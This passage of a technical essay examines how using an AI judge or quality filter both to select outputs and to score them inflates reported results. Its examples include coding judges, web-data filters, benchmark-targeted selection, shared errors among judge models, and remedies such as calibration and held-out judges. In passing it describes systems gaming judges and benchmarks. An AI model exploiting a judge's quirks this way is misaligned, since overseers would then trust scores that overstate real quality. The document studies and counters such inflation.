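As in the search and translation cases, using a judge only to pick outputs can inflate its scores, even without training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, judge its own programs and pick one it accepted. Zhou then ran the chosen programs on tests that the judge never saw. The gap is the share of chosen programs that the judge passes minus the share that pass the tests.

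With one program per problem, the gap between the judge's approval rate and the test pass rate was 0.20. With 16 programs to choose from, the gap rose to 0.588, while the pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. The judge therefore approved about 88% of the final programs.

As with the 25 continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, more candidates give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If all 16 candidate programs are wrong, a judge that accepts 40% of wrong programs at random will almost certainly accept at least one. Selection can then only return the wrong program the judge scores highest.

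Other judges then chose from the same 1,920 programs. Some of them used both a strict and a lenient version of the instructions.

| Judge | Gap, strict | Gap, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

A negative gap means the judge passed fewer programs than worked. Llama went from passing too few programs to passing far too many, although the programs were the same, so a developer could reach almost any conclusion by rewording the judge's instructions.

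Zhou found a gap in mathematics too. When Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 answers to each of 30 competition problems and chose among them, the gap was 0.348. This figure is rougher because about a third of the answers had no final result that a program could read.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou proposes that the judge write its own solution before it evaluates the candidate. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems.

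Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts on school mathematics problems, suppressing the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before scoring, but only 1.2% when made to write down an answer first.

In programming, the remedy depended on the judge's ability. It reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.378 to 0.227, but increased it for Qwen3-1.7B from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of the small model's own solutions were wrong. An open question, such as how to word medical advice, has no single answer to match, and Zhou leaves that case to future work.

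### What executed tests add

Running tests on the programs counts a wrong program against the model even if every judge accepts it, because the tests ignore how convincing the program looks. Before any selection, three judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, all accepted the same 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as independent errors would have produced. Comparing these judges' verdicts would show no disagreement about those programs.

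The school mathematics results show how far this can mislead a developer who uses the two-judge protocol. After the self-training, Gemma-3-12B accepted 92% of the wrong answers, up from 76%. From the rates Zhou reports, its overall pass rate would have risen from about 81% to 93%. If Gemma had been the gold judge, both curves would have risen, and the developer would have seen an improvement even though the answer key showed none.

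An answer key or a set of tests also makes the size of the gap interpretable. The gap between two judges' scores reflects the errors of both, so Yang and colleagues interpret only how it changes. When the judge approved 88% of programs and 29% worked, the difference measures how much the judge overstated the success rate, provided the tests are thorough enough to catch wrong programs. A developer who used these tests to select training programs would need new tests to evaluate the trained model.

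## Web-text quality filters tested by other measures

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers usually filter it with an automatic quality metric. They rarely report the finished model's score on that metric, and instead report how well the model predicts other text or answers benchmark questions. If the metric is a poor proxy for quality, the reported results can get worse, which would alert the developer to the problem.

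### How a classifier separates good text from ordinary pages

One popular kind of filter learns from two collections. The first is small and trusted, such as Wikipedia articles or well-written answers to questions, and the second is a sample of ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, describe a typical version:

1. A small model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that similar documents get similar lists.
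2. A simple classifier learns to tell the trusted documents from the ordinary pages, using equal numbers of each.
3. The classifier gives every page in the archive a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the page is to belong to the trusted collection.
4. The developers decide what share of the archive to keep, say 10%. They score a sample of pages and set the threshold at the score that a tenth of the sample exceeds.

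Nobody gives the classifier a definition of quality. It can use any feature that differs between the two collections, including topic, layout and length.

### Where stricter filtering began to hurt

OpenAI used a filter of this kind for GPT-3, discarding about 98.7% of its web data, and many developers assumed that stricter filtering always meant better training data. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) tested that assumption. Gao trained a classifier to distinguish OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, from unfiltered Common Crawl. As in GPT-3's filter, the threshold varied randomly from page to page, so some low-scoring pages were kept.

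Gao compared six filter settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of pages. For each setting, he collected 40 GB of filtered text, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on it and tested them on 13 tasks. Stricter settings used more of the archive to reach 40 GB, so a smaller training set could not explain any decline in performance.

Average accuracy rose at first and then fell. Some tasks showed no clear trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern, and the strictest filter was almost never the best. The turning point differed between tasks. The error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, not variation between training runs, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

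Gao speculates that the cause was Goodhart's law, specifically its regressional variant. But that variant ordinarily slows the gains without reversing them, as he noted in his later study of reward models.

A second experiment suggests another cause. Gao trained another classifier to recognise text that resembles books, and measured how much of it each filtered dataset contained. The share of book-like text stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of pages, and then dropped sharply. It should have risen as the junk disappeared if the filter had favoured good writing of every kind. Scores on LAMBADA, which uses passages from stories, began to fall when the filter discarded around 80% of pages. Text resembling medical abstracts became rarer even earlier.

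The filter was therefore discarding good text that did not look like OpenWebText2. This is closer to extremal Goodhart, because the score separated junk from decent pages but ranked the decent pages poorly. If Gao had judged his datasets by their average classifier score, the strictest filter would have looked best.

### Better benchmark results without a closer match

To test what such a filter selects, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a web archive of 32 trillion tokens, with five classifiers, each trained on a different trusted collection. They then trained models with 350 million parameters and measured their accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and their loss on the trusted collection.

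Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy. For four of the five trusted collections, it also made models better at predicting the trusted text, but only up to a point, after which they got worse. If the filter worked by finding pages like the trusted text, these predictions should have kept improving. With the strictest filters based on OpenOrca, a set of answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models predicted OpenOrca worse than a model trained on the unfiltered archive did. Both measures kept improving only when the filter used ARC-Easy itself as the trusted collection.

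The explanation lies in what the classifier estimates. For an ideal classifier,

score = p(trusted) ÷ (p(trusted) + p(web))

where p(trusted) and p(web) are how common a kind of document is in each collection. Suppose that encyclopedia articles make up 10% of the trusted collection and 5% of the web, while worked science problems make up 1% and 0.1%. The articles score 0.10 ÷ 0.15 = 0.67 and the science problems score 0.010 ÷ 0.011 = 0.91. A strict filter keeps only the science problems, although articles are ten times as common in the trusted collection. The classifier rewards a page for being unlike the web as well as for being like the trusted text.

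To check this, the researchers divided KnowledgePile, a trusted collection of scientific text, into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models' loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The high-scoring parts were the most similar to ARC-Easy, which explains how the benchmark result could improve while the average loss on the collection rose.

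The researchers also tried a method that selects pages to match the trusted collection as a whole. When the target was OpenOrca, models trained on these pages predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selections, but did worse on the benchmark. The researchers conclude that quality filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text, and advise against using it to pick out a tiny "golden" subset.

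Another experiment tested whether the classifier's score tracks quality more generally. The researchers damaged some documents by shuffling their tokens, and found that models trained on cleaner mixtures usually predicted the damaged mixtures better than models trained on those mixtures did. Training on higher-scoring pages gave no such consistent advantage. Models trained on pages with average scores predicted the top-scoring 5% of pages better than models trained on that 5% did, possibly because the average pages were more varied.

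One classifier also learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages. Removing the longest documents from OpenOrca did not fix this. The preference disappeared only when the researchers trained the classifier against web pages as short as OpenOrca's documents. They then tested models trained with a corrected filter on three sets of benchmarks and plotted the results, but did not report the size of the change as a number. If the uncorrected classifier had been used to score the models' own writing, it would have favoured a model that had learned to write briefly.

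### When no filter was the best filter

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether developers with enough computing power need to filter data at all. They applied five filters to a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The token counts below are calculated from the shares they report.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
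|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters and some similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass a quality classifier, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

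They trained models of several sizes on each dataset, repeating the text many times, to find the lowest loss achievable with each one. They measured loss on three other collections: C4, a set of educational web pages and a set of synthetic texts. All three are cleaner than the raw web, so this test should, if anything, have favoured the filters.

Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on data from any of the five filters, and larger models reached this point sooner. A 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool never caught up with models trained on data from four of the filters, even after 100 billion tokens. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

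These results do not show that the filters selected poor text, because the filtered datasets were much smaller than the pool. Training for 10 billion tokens repeats the whole pool about 15 times, but the DCLM-Baseline text about 700 times. Even if a filter ranked every page correctly, training on the full pool could give better results if the discarded pages contained anything useful. Mohri and colleagues partly addressed this by giving DCLM-Baseline 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. The pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training, but it was more than six times as big. Training on random samples the same size as each filtered dataset would show whether the filters selected better text than chance.

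Their tests with deliberately bad text also point to lost data as the cause. They added web pages whose words had been shuffled, which any sensible quality filter would reject. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with this text than with the pool alone, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, and the larger models could apparently use that information. The decline Gao found is better evidence of a bad proxy, because all his models were trained on the same amount of text.

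A developer with only enough compute to train on 1% of an archive must leave out the other 99% anyway, so a filter affects which pages are used but not how much data. At the lowest compute levels in the experiment, the unfiltered pool was the worst dataset. Larger pools also needed more training to beat RefinedWeb. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, but about ten passes through a 10-billion-token pool.

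Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb on a full archive of 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs at the time. This is a long extrapolation, because the archive is 24,000 times the size of their largest pool. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the main constraint.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend without repeating any data. On one web archive, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% to 30% as training compute increased from 10²⁰ to 10²³ operations. On another, it rose only to about 10%. A threshold that works well for a small model may therefore be too strict for a large one, even if the scores are equally accurate for both.

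### Selecting text that resembles the benchmark

Benchmarks often influence a filter before anyone uses them to report a result. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that the DCLM-Baseline team tried several trusted collections and compared the trained models on benchmarks. Mizrahi's group made this influence explicit by selecting web pages that resemble benchmark questions.

Their method starts with a sample of 10 million pages. They rank these pages by similarity to each benchmark question, and a page's score is its best rank for any question. A page therefore needs to resemble only one question closely to score well. The researchers then train a fast classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample, use it to score the whole archive, and keep the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

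One filter was made from ten standard benchmarks and another from 39 others. The table shows average scores for 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from one of two archives.

| Filter | Ten benchmarks, DCLM-RefinedWeb | Other 39, DCLM-RefinedWeb | Ten benchmarks, Nemotron-CC | Other 39, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
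| Similar to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| Similar to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

On DCLM-RefinedWeb, targeting the ten benchmarks raised their average by 3.2 points and left the average for the other 39 unchanged. Someone who saw only the ten would choose this filter, although DCLM-Baseline improved both sets. On Nemotron-CC, the targeted filter raised the average for the other 39 by 3.5 points, while DCLM-Baseline raised it by 5.4. On both datasets, the targeted filter produced a narrower model than the alternatives did.

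The filter based on the 39 other benchmarks raised the average for the ten reported benchmarks by 1.7 points on each archive. A further 1.5 points on DCLM-RefinedWeb, nearly half the total gain, and 0.9 points on Nemotron-CC appeared only when the filter targeted the ten reported benchmarks themselves.

Targeting a single benchmark had larger side effects. In shorter training runs, selecting pages that resembled TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, raised the TriviaQA score from 33.7 to 48.8. The same selection lowered the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, from 56.1 to 50.4.

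Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gains. The researchers selected pages with the benchmarks' training questions and removed DCLM-RefinedWeb passages that overlapped with the test questions. In the shorter runs, which scored 62.3, it made almost no difference to select with the test questions instead (62.4) or to skip the removal (62.5). They did not clean Nemotron-CC this way because it contains rephrased text that word matching would miss. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the term "benchmaxxing" for optimising towards a benchmark without training on its test examples. It corrects for leaks by marking every leaked example as wrong, but this would not remove gains that come from benchmaxxing.

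The models do answer more questions correctly, but the gain is misleading when a developer presents it as evidence of general ability. Mizrahi and colleagues draw the same conclusion and cite Goodhart's law.

### A filter and a judge from the same model family

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this specialisation by designing a filter for good writing in English and French, because popular filters favour educational pages, which resemble many benchmarks. They used Llama-3.1-70B to rate 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality on criteria such as accuracy, clarity, coherence and grammar, then trained a smaller classifier to predict the ratings.

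One of Godey and colleagues' Gaperon models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 68.1 on six English benchmarks, compared with 77.7 for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. However, when Llama-3.3-70B judged the models' continuations of recent research abstracts, it rated the Gaperon model above both OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1. Godey and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmarks miss part of a model's ability. That may be true, but the judge was closely related to the model that had rated the training pages, and it also scored coherence and grammar. It may therefore have rewarded features that the earlier model had selected. No people rated the continuations.

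The low benchmark scores are not clear evidence against the filter either. In a smaller test with equal amounts of English text, the strictest version of the filter and a leading educational filter gave the best benchmark results, ahead of unfiltered text. The full models also differed from the models they were compared with in other ways, including the amount of French in their training data.

Godey and colleagues also found that a quality filter can accidentally inflate benchmark results. Classifiers tend to give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. If all the leaked questions pass a filter that keeps a tenth of the archive, they become ten times as common in the training data. The higher benchmark score could then be mistaken for evidence that the filter had selected better text.

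## What held-out judges and other safeguards correct

The easiest check on a possibly inflated score is to have a held-out judge grade the model again. In the email example, this removed 40% of the inflation because the two judges' preferences had a correlation of 0.6, a number made up for the example. Two studies from 2025 measured how similar real language models' errors are.

### How often models make the same mistakes

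*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, against 12.7% for random choices. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but these gaps are large.

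Models from the same company shared more errors, which supports the usual advice to choose a second judge from another model family. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

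Kim and colleagues then used single models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. In an invented example, shared errors inflate a student's score. Out of 100 questions, the student gets 60 right and the judge gets 80 right, including 55 of the student's 60. Both are wrong on 15 questions. If their wrong answers match on 9 of those 15 (60%), the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 answers correct. If they match on only 5, the judge marks 55 + 5 = 60 correct, which happens to equal the student's true score.

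In the real data, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially related ones, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. Developers usually have a strong judge grade a small student model, so the error will tend to favour the student. But it will also favour the baseline model, so much of it may cancel out when the developer reports only the difference between the two models' scores.

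Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time and would give the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 14.7 ÷ 34.7, or 0.42. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their top choices.)

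Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. The control is imperfect because they measured accuracy on the multiple-choice version, while the judges marked the free-form one. They conclude that a held-out judge is not sufficient by itself.

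They also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. The models in their study are now old, and if the trend has continued, today's best judges share more errors than these figures suggest. Both studies measured factual mistakes, though, and judges' shared bias toward bullet points or confident prose could be stronger or weaker than their tendency to make the same factual mistakes.

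Adding more judges doesn't remove the bias they share with the selecting judge. Dietz and colleagues recommend a majority vote among several models, excluding any related to the system under evaluation. This protects against the quirks of one judge. But suppose the email company averages the scores of ten held-out judges, each with preferences as strong as the selecting judge's and a correlation of 0.6 with them. Each overstates the model's quality by 0.37 on average, so the panel does too. The panel's average would vary less than a single judge's score, which could make it look more trustworthy than it is.

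### An outside judge that found a larger gain

A second judge sometimes finds no problem. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, improved an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the agent's instructions after reading its attempts and the judges' comments, without training the agent itself. The agent, the rewriter and the judges were all OpenAI models, so the new instructions might have led the agent to write in a way that only OpenAI's judges preferred.

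To test this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 12 tasks. The new instructions raised the score by 0.129 according to Claude and by 0.069 according to the OpenAI judges, so the gain did not depend on a judge from the same family. Claude's larger figure is not evidence that the OpenAI judges understated the gain, because the spread of results on the study's main test implies a standard error of about 0.09 for a gain measured on 12 tasks.

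One of the researchers also labelled 48 pairs of claims and cited sources. The OpenAI judge and Claude each agreed with the researcher 80% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The OpenAI judge mostly erred by being too lenient, but this would not inflate the gain if it was equally lenient before and after the change.

The study did find a large overstatement with a different cause. The researchers scored seven sets of instructions on 24 tasks and chose the best, which showed a gain of 0.202. With the same judges, its gain was 0.079 on 500 new tasks about other topics. They attribute the difference mainly to picking a winner from a small, noisy sample. Having Claude rescore the reports from those 24 tasks could have removed some of the luck due to the judges' errors, but not the luck in the agent's own attempts, which takes new tasks to correct.

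### Reserving some metrics for evaluation

Pombal and colleagues suggest that competition organisers try to keep evaluation independent by splitting the metrics into two groups, one for developing systems and one reserved for evaluation. They add that this may not be enough, because translation metrics have related errors. Organisers can't know how independent the reserved group is without a good measure of how the metrics are related.

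For language-model judges, Dietz and colleagues propose reserving a whole model family for judging, hiding the judge's identity and prompt from participants, and changing judges between rounds. Secrecy makes deliberate gaming harder, but the team behind the search run uwc1 gamed the UMBRELA judge without using its prompt.

If the judge reserved for evaluation is the best one available, the developer has to filter with a worse one and may end up with worse training data. A reserved judge also becomes less useful as an independent check the more the developer relies on it to choose between filters. If a developer tries ten filters and keeps the one that the reserved judge scores highest, that judge is now part of the selection process.

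### Correcting scores with MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues' own remedy, MINTADJUST, estimates what the selecting metric would have scored an output if it had not helped to choose it. Their test case was the translation system TOWER-V2, which had used COMET to choose among its candidate translations. The method has four steps:

1. Collect translations that no metric helped to choose, such as TOWER-V2's ordinary output.
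2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a small statistical model to predict COMET's score for a translation from the other metrics' scores.
4. Score the translations that COMET did choose with the other metrics only, and use the prediction in place of COMET's own score.

For example, translations with certain scores on the other metrics might usually get 84 from COMET. If a translation chosen using COMET has those scores but gets 87 from COMET, MINTADJUST reports about 84. The method needs no human ratings.

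The researchers checked the results against human ratings with soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how certain each ranking is. For each pair of systems, it compares two p-values for one system being better than the other, one from the human ratings and one from the metric. If these are 0.02 and 0.30, the pair scores 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The table shows averages over 11 language pairs, using only comparisons that involve TOWER-V2.

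| Metric | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, the selecting metric | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST's average advantage over the uncorrected metric, COMET, is 0.0001 overall and 0.0071 among strong systems. The differences are larger for some language pairs and go in both directions. From English to Japanese, MINTADJUST scored 0.602 and COMET 0.548, but from English to Ukrainian, MINTADJUST scored 0.715 and COMET 0.814.

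The table also gives little support for simply switching metrics. MetricX and XCOMET were not used to choose TOWER-V2's translations, yet they ranked the system slightly less accurately than COMET did. An unrelated metric can inflate scores less and still be less accurate overall if it makes more errors of other kinds. Because this test concerns rankings, it can't show which metric came closest to the true size of TOWER-V2's lead.

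Other versions of MINTADJUST did better. The best reached 0.8656, using only metrics that compare a translation with a human reference and learning from all the other systems' translations. But a simple average of the same metrics reached 0.8457, so much of the improvement came from the choice of metrics rather than the correction. Pombal and colleagues compared these versions on the same human ratings, so the best result probably includes some luck.

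MINTADJUST can remove only the part of the inflation that the other metrics don't share. If they reward the same features as COMET, their scores rise too, which raises the prediction. The method would also be harder to apply to filtering. A developer can usually turn off output selection to get unaffected translations from the same system, but can't easily produce a version of a finished model trained without filtering. Learning the correction from other systems worked about as well in this test, but Pombal and colleagues did not try the method on models trained on filtered data.

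### Calibrating a judge

A language-model judge can also be adjusted. Li and colleagues tested five remedies for GPT-4's favouritism on comparisons that people had already decided. They measured favouritism by error bias, the difference between two error rates. Suppose the judge wrongly chose the favoured model's answer in 30 of 100 comparisons where people preferred the rival's, and wrongly chose the rival's answer in 12 of 100 where people preferred the favoured model's. The error bias would be 30 − 12 = 18 points.

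| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing before judging | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| A correction learned from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Three of the five corrections made the bias slightly worse. Contextual calibration worked best. It estimates the judge's bias on held-out comparisons similar to the one being judged, then adjusts the verdict to offset it. Applying a single correction to every comparison did worst, perhaps because the bias varies between kinds of question and an average adjustment is wrong for most of them.

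Li and colleagues call these results preliminary and give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise. A low error bias also doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, because a judge that chose at random would make both kinds of error half the time and score zero. The main text describes the data as comparisons that include an answer from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, while the appendix describes it as GPT-4's own answers paired with a student's. If the appendix is right, the measure would partly reflect GPT-4's preference for its own writing.

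The result of calibrating a judge depends heavily on which answers are used. In the email example, the judge's errors average zero over the original 100,000 replies, so checking a random sample of them would reveal nothing to correct. On the trained model's answers, the errors average 0.62. Suppose the company has the judge score 5,000 of those answers, has people rate 200 of them on the same scale, and finds that the judge's scores for the 200 are 0.62 too high on average. It can then subtract 0.62 from the judge's average of 1.86 and report 1.24. The company will need a new correction for next month's model. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating every combination of judge and model against known answers.

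Dietz and colleagues describe a similar practice at Valence, a coaching service. Valence found that language models gave its automated coach higher marks than people did. It now uses separate models for coaching and scoring, and calibrates the scorer against human labels.

### What human ratings cost and where they fail

Calibration and most of the stronger safeguards depend on people. The number of ratings needed depends on the size of the difference between the models being compared. Suppose the quality of individual answers from the email models has a standard deviation of 1 and the raters make no mistakes. To confirm that the filtered model, at 1.24, is better than the random baseline, at 0, the company needs only a dozen or so ratings of each. For an 80% chance of distinguishing it from the rival filter's model, at 1.39, the company needs about 700 ratings of each. Rating both models'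 answers to the same emails would reduce that number, but real raters disagree, which increases it.

This may explain why many studies use people to confirm that a filter helped, but few use them to choose between good filters.

Human ratings are also not independent if the raters rely on a model. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who first saw a language model's verdict tended to adopt it, even when it was clearly wrong. As raters tire, they can start approving verdicts without checking them. One safeguard is to insert some deliberately wrong labels and reward raters for catching them. If raters miss most of these, their agreement with the model is little evidence that it is correct. Having people rate before they see the model's verdict is safer still, but it loses most of the time the model would have saved.

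Some evaluations rely on information only people have, such as a private list of points that a good answer should cover. But if a language model can guess the list, a system can tailor its answers to the list without seeing it. To test for this, Dietz and colleagues suggest having a model guess the list and checking whether the ranking of systems changes when they are scored against the guesses instead of the original.

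Teams often validate a judge with a small human study and then rely on the judge alone. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of dialogue systems in which automatic scores ranked the systems exactly as people did, but agreement on individual answers was as low as 0.12. They therefore recommend comparing individual labels as well as rankings. They also recommend repeating the comparison on current systems, because a judge that scored old systems correctly may misjudge new ones.

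### Checks that a program can make

Running code or comparing an answer with a key works only for tasks with a definite result, but many other tasks have parts that a program can check. Lumer and colleagues scored citations partly by looking up whether each cited address existed in the agent's document collection. On 200 new tasks, that score rose from 0.827 to 0.913. The lookup involved no judge, so a judge's preferences could not have produced the increase. Judges scored whether the source supported the claim, and that score rose from 0.527 to 0.622. Reporting the two scores separately shows readers how much of the gain depends on a judge.

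Developers can also build tasks so that the right answer is known in advance. The design company Canva could not let its staff read users' private documents to evaluate its search engine. Dietz and colleagues describe how Canva had a language model invent a document, similar documents as distractors, and a query that someone looking for the original might type. The correct result is the original document, so nobody has to judge relevance. Canva based the documents and queries on statistics from real use and later tested changes to the search engine on real users, which guards against unrealistic queries.

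Such checks cover less than they seem to. A web address may exist but lead to a useless page, and a program may pass its tests but be impossible to maintain. Tests also miss some errors, and if the filter and the evaluation use the same kind of tests, both will miss the same errors.

### Judges that disagreed before training

When a model does well with the selecting judge and poorly with a held-out one, the judges may have disagreed from the start, as a dispute in drug discovery shows. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that training taught the model to exploit the selecting judge.

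Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, studied programs that design molecules to score highly on a classifier. The score is the share of the classifier's decision trees that predict the molecule will act on a given protein. The researchers split each dataset in half and trained three classifiers. The programs optimised their molecules against the first, which was trained on one half. The "model control" was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the "data control" was trained on the other half. As the programs ran, the optimised score kept rising, while the two control scores ended up much lower and sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the programs were exploiting quirks of the classifier they were optimising against.

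Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, checked whether the classifiers gave similar scores before any optimisation. They set aside a tenth of the real molecules before training any classifier, added close chemical relatives to get smoother estimates, and scored them all. For one protein, EGFR, the molecules that scored highest on the classifier used for optimisation got 0.5 to 0.6 on it but less than 0.2 on the data control. No program had optimised these molecules, so the gap came from the classifiers.

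They then calculated the range of control scores to expect at each level of the optimised score, and the designed molecules' control scores did not fall below it. In two further tasks, they arranged for the classifiers to agree beforehand, and the gap mostly disappeared. However, they also changed the molecules that the programs started from, so the better agreement may not have been the only cause.

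Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the programs may still have exploited quirks. Even when the classifiers agreed, they all missed that some of the designed molecules were chemically implausible, with features such as long chains held together by sulphur bonds. A later review, *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, still lists exploitation of the scoring function as a risk.

The email example shows that this kind of check can help explain where a gap between judges came from, but a normal gap doesn't mean that the score is right. In the original archive, replies that score 1.86 with the selecting judge average only 1.21 with the held-out judge, because part of the 1.86 comes from luck and part from preferences specific to the selecting judge. The trained model also averages 1.86 with the selecting judge, but 1.61 with the held-out one. That is higher than the 1.21 we would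 expect from the archive, so by Langevin and colleagues' test, training has not widened the disagreement. Yet a third of the model's gain is still inflation.

Renz and colleagues suggested stopping the optimisation when the control scores stop rising. This requires holding back data to train the control, which is a drawback when data is scarce. The EGFR dataset contained only 40 active molecules, and halving it made every classifier worse.

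### A crossed test of two filters

A team choosing between two filters can measure directly how much each metric favours the model trained on its own selections. Pombal and colleagues' comparison of translation filters had most of the necessary parts, but no human ratings of the trained models. With metrics A and B, the full procedure is:

1. Remove duplicates and obvious rubbish from the pool, so that the random sample is a fair opponent.
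2. Draw three training sets of equal size: the examples that A scores highest, the examples that B scores highest, and a random sample.
3. Train the same starting model on each set, at least three times with different random seeds.
4. Have all the models answer the same new prompts.
5. For each prompt, compare the filtered models' answers with the random model's answer, using A, B and human raters who don't know which model wrote what.

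If a metric scores answers one at a time, the answer with the higher score wins. Win rates put A, B and the raters on the same scale, and the random model's win rate is 50% by definition. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Win rate by A | Win rate by B | Win rate by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered with A | 70% | 64% | 60% |
| Filtered with B | 63% | 68% | 61% |

Metric A overstates its own model's win rate by 70 − 60 = 10 points and the other model's by 63 − 61 = 2, so it favours its own model by 8 points. Metric B overstates its own model's win rate by 7 points and the other's by 4, so it favours its own by 3.

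Each metric gives the highest score to the model trained on data it filtered, while people see almost no difference between the two models. Both filters clearly beat random selection, and the team could reasonably choose the cheaper one. If the team had filtered with A and used B as its only held-out judge, it would have reported 64%, removing 6 of the 10 points of inflation.

The team can get part of the result without human judges. Metric A scores its own model 70 − 63 = 7 points above the other, and metric B scores its own 68 − 64 = 4 points above. These gaps total 11 points, the same as the 8 and 3 points of favouritism combined, because the human scores cancel out. The team still needs human judges to find out how the 11 points divide between the metrics and how much both metrics overrate every filtered model.

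With 400 human comparisons for each model, each human win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is enough to show that filtering helped. The estimates of favouritism have a margin of about 7 points, even if the team runs A and B on enough prompts to make their sampling error negligible. The 8-point estimate for A would barely exceed that margin, and the 3-point estimate for B would fall within it. About 2,100 comparisons per model would reduce the margin for favouritism to 3 points. Because random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, the team should have several people vote on each comparison and check how often they agree.
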